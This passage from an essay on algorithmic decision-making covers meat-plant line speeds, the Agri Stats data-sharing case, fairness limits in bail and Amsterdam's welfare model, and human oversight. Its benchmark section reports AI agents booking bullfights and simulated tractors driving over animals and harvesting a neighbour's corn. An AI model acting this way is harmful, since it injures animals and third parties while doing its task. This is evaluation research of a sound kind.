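| Moderate to severe arm or hand pain in the past year | 40% | 43% |
| Did risk rise with line speed? | No | At one plant; it fell at another, and four showed no link |
| Did risk rise with pieces handled per worker? | Yes | Yes |

*The share of pork workers at high risk is for the faster speeds.*

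The last two rows are compatible because a plant can add staff when it speeds up its line. If four workers share a line of 140 birds a minute, each handles 35. Five workers on a line of 175 also handle 35 each, but four would have to handle about 44. The poultry plants with faster lines often had more staff on a job or ran the line for that job more slowly. For some cutting jobs, though, the extra staff did not bring each worker's pace down to that of the slower plants.

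The pork study had a stronger design, because it measured the same plants at both speeds. At the plant where risk rose, 27% of workers moved from low to high risk when the line sped up and only 3% moved the other way. The plant where risk fell had the fewest pieces per worker in most areas. The pain results were less reassuring than the risk scores, because the odds of pain rose by 31% for every 100 extra pigs an hour. If 40% of workers were in pain at one speed, about 47% would be in pain at 100 more pigs an hour. With only six plants, other differences between them may explain part of this.

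Both studies probably understate the harm because they could not include people who had already left. At the seven poultry plants that reported staff turnover, it averaged 86% in 2023. Workers who quit because of pain were missing from the data, which may be why pain was no more common among the poultry workers who handled the most pieces. Of the poultry workers who reported moderate to severe pain to the researchers, 44% had not told their supervisor or the plant's nurse.

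Line speed is a poor proxy for the strain on a worker's hands. The poultry study found no link between line speed and injury risk, but that finding depends on how many people the plants employed. If plants were allowed to run faster lines without having to add staff, they could save money on both speed and staffing. A limit on pieces per worker would control the strain more directly, although inspectors would find it harder to check.

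The government has proposed faster lines without such a limit. In *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (February 2026), FSIS proposed letting chicken plants in its newer inspection system run at up to 175 birds a minute, a speed some already reach under waivers. Plants would no longer have to send the agency a yearly statement on worker safety. A matching proposal would remove the maximum speed for pork plants. FSIS tried this in 2019, but a union sued, and a federal court ruled partly in the union's favour in 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026).

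The USDA (2026) expects faster lines to lower the price of food. Opponents answered in a letter published by Senator Booker's office (2026) that raising speed limits without new safeguards would worsen the risks. Both measures were still proposals at the end of May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026).

FSIS also wants to drop some requirements because it believes they exceed its legal authority (*Constituent Update*, 2026). Worker safety is the job of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, but FSIS sets line speeds, so responsibility for injuries is split between the two agencies.

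### Agri Stats and the price of meat

A meat company can also raise its profits by learning what its rivals charge and pay. Agri Stats, a firm in Indiana, took figures directly from meat companies' accounting systems, audited and standardised them, and sent them back in weekly and monthly reports. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (2026), the participating companies accounted for more than 90% of chicken sales, 90% of turkey sales and 80% of pork sales in the United States.

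According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the sales reports showed a company how its price for each product, such as boneless chicken breast in a particular type of package, compared with the national average and where it ranked among the sellers. They also showed how much more the company would earn by charging the average. If a company sold a million pounds a month at $2.40 a pound when the average was $2.50, the report would show a possible gain of $100,000 a month. The company would also know that a supermarket that refused the increase would struggle to find a cheaper supplier.

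Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to meat buyers, farmers or workers, so supermarkets had no comparable figures. The Justice Department sued in September 2023, and six states later joined the suit. The department argued that exchanging the data reduced competition, even though some of it was averaged or anonymous. A company has less reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to notice and do the same.

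Marc Rysman, an economist working for the government, found that chicken companies were nearly twice as likely to raise a price Agri Stats had marked low as they were to cut one it had marked high. In a competitive market, the two should be about equally likely if other conditions are the same. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in 2019, after private lawsuits. Rysman estimated that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after allowing for other influences on price.

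This evidence is substantial, but it was never tested at trial, and the figures are upper estimates from one side's expert. Companies that had just been sued over price-fixing might have competed harder whether or not the reports continued, which would make the reports' effect look larger than it was.

The evidence on wages is weaker. The reports covered the pay of workers and farmers, and an employer that knows what every rival pays has little reason to offer more than it must. Poultry workers sued on this basis, and Agri Stats agreed to limit what its reports contain. MLex's *Agri Stats' settlement in US poultry plant wage-fixing case gets final approval* (2026) reports that a judge gave the settlement final approval in March 2026. But a settlement doesn't establish that wages fell, and the government's published account of Rysman's work gives estimates for meat prices but none for wages.

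Agri Stats has called the government's claims baseless and said its services lower prices (The Cattle Site, *DOJ to settle Agri Stats case in meat price crackdown*, 2026). Its president told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company had been instrumental in making the chicken industry more efficient. The Justice Department accepts that shared data can help a wasteful firm copy a better one. This is a reasonable defence of reports on subjects such as feed use, but it doesn't explain why a company needed to know which of its customers were paying less than average.

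In February 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the government's case before trial, and the two sides settled in May, days before the trial was due to start. Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement ends the sales reports and requires most other figures to be industry-wide averages, with an average age of at least 45 days. Agri Stats must also offer most of its remaining reports to any interested American buyer, and a monitor will check its compliance for up to seven years.

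Agri Stats already has to follow these terms, but the settlement becomes a final judgment only if the court finds it in the public interest. No report of approval had appeared by early December 2026. Critics think the terms are too weak. In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, the American Economic Liberties Project objects that Agri Stats' consultants can still meet with competing meat companies and that only an unenforceable promise stops the consultants from giving advice on prices.

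Private cases have had mixed results. In September 2026 a judge approved a settlement between Agri Stats and chicken consumers that paid the consumers nothing, on the grounds that the company's changes in behaviour were valuable in themselves (Vickers, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*, 2026). In litigation over turkey prices, a judge let some buyers take claims against Tyson and one other company to trial but ruled for other defendants (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*). Turkey buyers also won final approval in November for settlements worth about $90 million (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026).

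### Monitoring farm workers

Farms can collect detailed data on individual workers too. In an orchard, for example, a scanner can record every box that each picker fills. If the farm pays by the box, an accurate count protects pickers from being cheated, but a manager can also use it to set targets.

Targets based on a crew's own results can rise even if nobody works faster. Suppose five pickers fill 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 boxes an hour, and the manager sets the target at their average of 10. If the two slowest pickers lose their jobs for missing it, the average of the other three is 11, and that becomes the new target. The picker who fills 10 boxes an hour now misses the target, although she is working as fast as before.

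The slaughter plant studies cannot show how often farms do this or whether it injures people, because they measured the pace of work and not the effects of monitoring. They do suggest what would happen if monitoring made people work faster. In the pork plants, each extra piece a worker handled per minute was associated with 7% higher odds of being at high risk. If that link is causal, three extra pieces a minute would raise the share of workers at high risk from 46% to about 51%. The monitoring records could instead help workers if a safety inspector could see them and the law limited the pace of work.

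### Do precision tools favour large farms?

The philosopher Megan Moss argues in *What AI-driven optimisation means for the farmer* that large industrial farms supply too much of the data behind farming software, and smallholders too little. The software may then give small farms worse advice. If they stop using it, or go out of business, the next version will have even less data from farms like theirs. This feedback loop is plausible, but Moss provides no measurements to support it. She also warns that such tools favour what is easy to count, such as yield, over biodiversity, and she wants farmers to help design them.

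Cost could have a similar effect. If a monitoring system costs $20,000 a year and saves $40 per cow, it pays only on farms with more than 500 cows. A farm with 2,000 cows would gain $60,000 a year, while one with 200 would lose $12,000. The larger farm's advantage per cow would disappear if the maker instead charged $20 per cow, since both farms would then gain $20 on each animal. Software might help small farms more than large ones if it replaced expert advice that only large farms could afford. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to compare the profits and survival of small farms that did and did not adopt the tools, and account for successful farms being better able to afford them.

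Small producers can also lose out because they have no access to the data. A chicken grower negotiating her contract could not buy Agri Stats' figures, but the company she was negotiating with could. Under the settlement, an association of growers should be able to buy the remaining reports for no more than small meat companies pay on average.

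## Can moral constraints be built into the system?

Courts, cities and AI developers have all tried to write moral limits into software. Such a limit usually involves a trade-off, which researchers can sometimes measure, and it covers only the harms somebody thought to name.

### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can change what a system predicts, how it learns, or how an organisation uses the system's output. Choosing what to predict comes first, because a fairness constraint cannot fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black by predicting illness instead of cost, and chicken breeders reduced leg defects by adding leg health to their breeding index.

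The designer can also limit disparity during training, which normally adjusts a model until its predictions fit past data as closely as possible. She can require that a gap between two groups, such as the difference in their false positive rates, stay below a set size. She can also give some past cases more weight than others.

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores or decisions. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes several ways to do this. One method replaces each defendant's risk score with a rank within their racial group. A Black defendant who is riskier than 90% of Black defendants gets the same score as a White defendant who is riskier than 90% of White defendants, so a single cut-off detains the same share of each group. Another method sorts defendants into bands by a factor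 such as previous convictions, then adjusts decisions so that detention rates within each band are equal across races.

### What a fairness limit costs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat bail as a constrained optimisation problem. In a simplified form, the court has to

maximise Σ dᵢ(pᵢ − c), subject to R_A = R_B.

Here dᵢ is 1 if the court detains defendant i and 0 if it releases her, pᵢ is her chance of committing a violent crime if released, and c is the burden of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. R is the quantity the court wants to equalise between groups A and B, such as their detention rates or false positive rates.

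Without the limit, the court should detain everyone whose risk is above c. With it, the best rule still uses cut-offs, but generally a different one for each group. Suppose c is 0.15, the groups are the same size, and group A has more high-risk members. To equalise detention rates, the court might have to raise A's cut-off to 0.20 and lower B's to 0.10. The limit then has the same effect as adding 0.05 to c for members of A and subtracting 0.05 for members of B. The court would detain a member of B with a risk of 0.12 and release a member of A with a risk of 0.18.

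To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers built a new risk model from the records of 3,377 defendants in ProPublica's Broward County data. They assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants under every rule, and compared the best rule under each limit with the best rule without any limits.

| What the court equalises | Detainees whom the unlimited rule would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
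|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Detaining 30% of these defendants means jailing about 1,010 people. Equal detention rates would therefore jail about 170 people in place of 170 riskier ones. But the unlimited rule also harms people. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%.

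The estimates rely on arrest records, so part of the apparent downside of a fairness limit may come from uneven policing. They also depend heavily on the assumption that the court detains 30% of defendants. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. A court that accepted this would detain very few people of any race, so a fairness limit would change few of its decisions.

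Using the same cut-off for everyone does not guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every White defendant. Among both Black and White defendants, 20% would reoffend, and the cut-off for detention is a 30% risk. The official uses past arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores past arrests for White defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. His scores are calibrated and he applies one cut-off to everyone, yet he detains only Black defendants. An auditor would have to see which information he used for each group, because the scores and outcomes alone would not reveal the discrimination.

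### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019 officials in Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications the city should investigate. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city's investigators can demand applicants' bank records and visit their homes without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. With Smart Check, the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

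Officials knew about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and took unusual care. They chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city commissioned a review from the consultancy Deloitte and assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check every application that Smart Check flagged, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

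The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the designers to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city went ahead. Stronger procedural rights might not have changed the council's position. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

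Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, later audited the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first. The results for the original model depend heavily on which measure is used.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
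|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that the same share of every group would be investigated needlessly. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not protect every honest applicant equally. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the city had cut wrongful flags to 13.7% of the non-Dutch group, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch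 applicant.

In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

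To correct the model, the designers reweighted its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Suppose, for example, that 240 of 600 Western applicants (40%) and 240 of 400 non-Western applicants (60%) deserved investigation. The designers would count each Western applicant who deserved investigation as 1.2 people and each non-Western one as 0.8. They would count each remaining Western applicant as about 0.87 people and each remaining non-Western one as 1.3. Both groups would then have a rate of 48%, and the model would no longer learn that facts associated with a non-Western nationality are signs of an error.

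Reweighting removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap on the measure in the table's last row, and it made the model more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city's bias tests had not covered.

### The pilot and its disputed results

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The model led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem barely changed.

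Investigations probably increased because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off. Nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

The city's own account, on its research website openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the false positives are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare it with.

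"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. A pilot this small could not show whether the model discriminated against women, and the city had promised a fair model.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The project manager had wanted about another 12 months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. It had measured their bias but not corrected it, and it repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject. The public register lists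 Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the old method on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### Objections to fairness as the goal

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no technical change could have saved Smart Check. Reweighting by nationality might leave a bias against migrant women, and correcting that might leave a bias against migrant women in certain postcodes. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

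Narayanan objects more generally that fairness measures can at best alert an organisation to a problem and should never serve as constraints. Sellers of hiring software, for instance, advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. A tool that scored everybody at random would pass a test for equal treatment. One tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant. Employers mostly use these products to fill low-paid jobs, so the indignity of being scored this way falls on poorer people, and comparing applicants for the same job will not reveal that.

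In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan go further and criticise the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and make a decision about her based on the prediction. Such systems tend to share the same flaws. The outcome in the data differs from the one that matters, the training data differ from real cases, and human lives are hard to predict. Even an accurate prediction may not show what would help. Because these flaws are so common, they argue, developers should have to justify their systems rather than leave critics to prove harm in each case. Smart Check looked for errors in applications already submitted, which is easier than predicting the future, but its training data did not match real applications.

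Ben Green, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, develops an alternative in his book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026). He contrasts it with "algorithmic formalism", his name for how universities usually teach data science. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he describes a model his team built to help Memphis decide which run-down properties to repair or demolish. The city had no money to do either, and the software soon stopped working because nobody could maintain it. Green therefore judges an algorithm by what happens after an organisation adopts it, and gives less weight to its accuracy or fairness scores.

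### Why write the limits down?

People who favour explicit limits can accept much of this criticism. A fairness limit does not show that a system works or that anyone should use it. But the usual alternative is a human process with no stated limit. Amsterdam's caseworkers had screened applications for years before the city measured their bias, which it did only to have a baseline for the model. Once the city had stated which gap it wanted to close, reporters could check the result and a politician could stop the project for failing.

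Narayanan's own essay supports part of this reply. Officials often settle on a policy without agreeing on the values behind it, whereas an algorithm requires someone to state its goals. He doubts that officials can do a good job of this in advance, because people often discover how much they value liberty or safety only when they compare particular policies. He also accepts that when the problem really was just a discriminatory algorithm, companies and governments have usually been willing to fix it under public or legal pressure.

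Explicit limits are most useful as conditions that a system must meet before anyone relies on it, but they protect only the groups and interests they list. Smart Check became worse for parents partly because nobody at the city had thought to list them. The reporters who noticed the problem were using their own list of groups.

### Wrongs that society does not recognise

Designers will not build in a constraint against a harm that their society regards as normal. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives two arguments that every society, including our own, should expect to be committing serious wrongs without realising it.

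The inductive argument is that almost every past society did something people now regard as monstrous, such as keeping slaves or waging wars of conquest, and that most of its members saw nothing wrong with it. They too thought they were civilised, so our own confidence is weak evidence that we are different.

One reply is that we can condemn those societies only if our moral views have improved, and if they have, fewer errors should remain. This weakens the argument without defeating it, since a society can correct many grave errors and still be committing another. Moreover, enslaved people knew that slavery harmed them, and slave-owners could have learned this by asking. A society that consults the people its practices harm should therefore miss fewer wrongs, although consultation does not help animals or people who do not exist yet.

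The disjunctive argument rests on the number of ways a society can go wrong. It may be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, or what it owes to foreigners, prisoners and future generations. Suppose there are 12 possible catastrophes and the chance of avoiding each is 90%. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so there is about a 72% chance of at least one.

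That figure depends on both assumptions. If the chance of each catastrophe is 2% instead of 10%, the chance of at least one drops to 22%. The errors may also have a common cause, such as too narrow a view of whose interests count. If either all 12 possible catastrophes were real or none were, the chance of at least one would be only 10%. The chance goes up slightly when two errors exclude each other. For example, having children might be a serious wrong, or having too few might be, but hardly both. The argument shows that someone who thinks each candidate improbable can't conclude that there is no catastrophe, though it doesn't establish that one is likely.

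Neither argument shows what the wrong is, so a designer cannot use either one to decide what to prohibit. Williams concludes that a society should work hard to find its own errors and stay able to change quickly when it finds one.

The philosopher William MacAskill worries about losing that ability. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he uses the term *value lock-in* for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. Advanced AI could cause this, because software can copy its goals exactly and does not die, so whoever controlled it could keep it pursuing the same aims indefinitely. MacAskill also argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If so, a world that had locked in the values of 1700 might still have slaves. If Williams is right about the present, locking in today's values would probably preserve some equally serious wrong.

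For now, developers replace their models every few months, and the values in software change faster than those in most laws or religions. MacAskill worries about a future system, or a government using one, that is powerful enough to prevent such changes, a possibility that no past case tests directly.

Moral constraints can themselves contribute to lock-in. Suppose manufacturers built the invented barn's cap of 12 birds per square metre into ventilation equipment that no farmer could alter. The equipment would prevent a farmer from stocking 20, but it would still permit 12 if researchers later found that chickens need twice as much space. A good constraint has to be hard for the optimiser to evade and reasonably easy for the public to revise.

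### Do AI agents take animals into account?

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up the wrongs that people overlook. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested them on 1,003 statements that take the use of animals for granted, such as praise for a durable pair of buffalo-hide boots. More than half were about animals raised for meat. The models were asked whether each statement was *speciesist*, meaning biased against a being because of its species, and whether it was morally wrong. They often recognised the bias but rarely condemned it. Most people would also find the boots acceptable, so a low score on this test may mean only that a model shares the common view.

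A model's opinions are a poor guide to what it will do as an *agent*, a program that takes actions for its user. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with tools to search for and book tourist activities. The user never mentioned animals. In one of the 13 scenarios, the user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and scored 156 attempts per model.

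An agent that chose at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 were lowest, at 19%. But the researchers had deliberately written the harmful option to match the request best, so even an agent indifferent to animal welfare would score below 65%. They also have no figures for human travel agents, who might well book the bullfight. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its agent, was more informative. When the prompt described a travel company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" involved, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, averaging 48.

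The differences between scenarios bear on Williams's argument. The agents avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time and a camel ride in Morocco 2%. They avoided activities more often when a larger share of the public discussion was about animal welfare. With only 13 scenarios this is tentative, but it suggests that the models avoid wrongs that many people have criticised and repeat the ones that people accept.

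*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove simulated tractors through 30 harvests each. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or steer round it, which usually took 2 extra units. The tractors never ran out of fuel. One version of the prompt told the model that its team would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and morality, and the other left out morality. Neither gave any instruction about animals. Eight models produced comparable results with both prompts.

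| Model | Animals driven over, morality in the prompt | Animals driven over, no mention of morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All the models avoided rocks, which would damage the tractor, so they understood the controls. Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini do not reason before they answer, and when the researchers switched off Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning, its kill rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%. Sparing the animals did not have to mean harvesting much less corn, since GPT-5.6 Terra killed the fewest animals and harvested the most corn.

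This is only a game, and some models wrote as much in their reasoning. The prompts also stated that flattening anything except a rock carried no penalty, which a model might interpret as permission. Even so, the results suggest that adding a line of text is an unreliable way to make a model act ethically. Four bullet points about how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39% and Claude Sonnet 5's from about 3% to 18%. The request for moral conduct also did not reduce theft from the neighbour's field. The game included a direct question about each animal, but it listed the neighbour's corn as just another place to harvest.

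Every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. This may be because farmed animals are somebody's property, in which case some of the apparent concern for animals was concern for their owners.

Developers' published rules contain little about animals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists the welfare of non-human beings among many values to weigh, but none of its few absolute prohibitions mentions them. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk but requires no particular test for it.

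A model that only weighs a value against other goals may violate it more often when respecting it takes more resources. With morality in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when steering round one took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when avoiding them took the most fuel, which is closer to what Nozick meant by a side constraint.

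## Can a human reviewer stop an unjust decision?

*Human oversight* means that a person can review, change or stop a system's decision. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Oversight is attractive because a reviewer might notice a harm that the designer forgot to include in the objective. In practice, reviewers often disagree with software for bad reasons or fail to disagree when they should.

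### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 wrong, and a reviewer overrides 100 of them. If she picks them at random, she corrects about 20 mistakes and spoils about 80 good decisions, so total errors rise from 200 to about 260. To reduce errors, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find. She is most likely to succeed if she has relevant information that the system lacks.

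The reviewer also needs time to use that information, the authority to act on it, a reason to object and a standard for judging whether a decision is bad. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces privacy rules within the EU's institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different amounts of help. Advisers could move a person to another group. But the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade it.

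In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff had no reason to object. Software compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices, which employees were supposed to check. Because management set targets for the number of notices, many employees sent them out without checking them properly.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's research centre ran one of the largest tests of whether reviewers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for performance at work. They also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to pay back,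 as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" kind predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality, which reduced its measured accuracy by about seven percentage points.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

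The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a bias against women. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality.

The reviewers often disagreed with the software. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than *automation bias*, the tendency to accept its output without looking for contrary evidence. An AI acting alone would have picked the higher-graded applicant every time, so the reviewers reduced the generic AI's discrimination. They did not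 eliminate it, because whether they followed the advice had little to do with whether it was fair.

Reviewers' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers had also worried that prejudiced reviewers might use a fair grade as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely, but this did not happen.

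The best-known finding is that participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. It comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, and nobody in the experiment had an employer to please. The finding is still plausible, because most people who review hiring or lending decisions work for the firm that profits from them.

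The design also left out much of what a reviewer needs. The professionals never met the applicants, saw only the six characteristics that the generic AI had already used, and got no feedback on their choices. Their pay depended on applicants' performance, so they had a financial reason to follow a discriminatory AI, and only a warning discouraged them from doing so. The experiment is good evidence that adding a person is not enough to prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence about a reviewer who can interview applicants and whose employer rewards her for catching unfair advice.

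### When judges overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large US city in the mid-Atlantic region. An algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges jailed 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. Out of every 100 defendants, judges therefore overrode the algorithm to jail about ten and to release about nine.

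A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting them. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those miss court or get rearrested. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have reduced that figure to 16%, her discretion has raised misconduct by two percentage points. Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from cases randomly assigned to judges who released nearly everyone like them.

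On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

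The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, although that arrest had almost no bearing on the new cases.

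Judges in this court worked in poor conditions. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, rarely asked the defendant anything, and usually finished the hearing in less than five minutes. The study also measures their success by the outcome the algorithm predicts. This is a reasonable test of whether they did their job, because the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. But if a judge released someone because heavy policing had inflated his arrest record, and the same policing led to another arrest, the study would count her decision as a mistake.

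Sentencing judges may pursue other aims, and their overrides follow a different pattern. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the Virginia score meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges followed fewer than half of its recommendations to spare offenders incarceration. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same guideline sentence. After Virginia introduced the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the score.

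The same discretion worked against Black defendants. Among people with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare a Black defendant than a White one with the same score. The researchers found no effect of the score on racial disparities statewide, but in the courts where it had most influence, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to White defendants'. Overrides explain only part of this, because Black defendants also had higher scores. A ban on overrides would not clearly have helped, since the researchers' simulations suggest that always following the score might also have widened the racial gap slightly.

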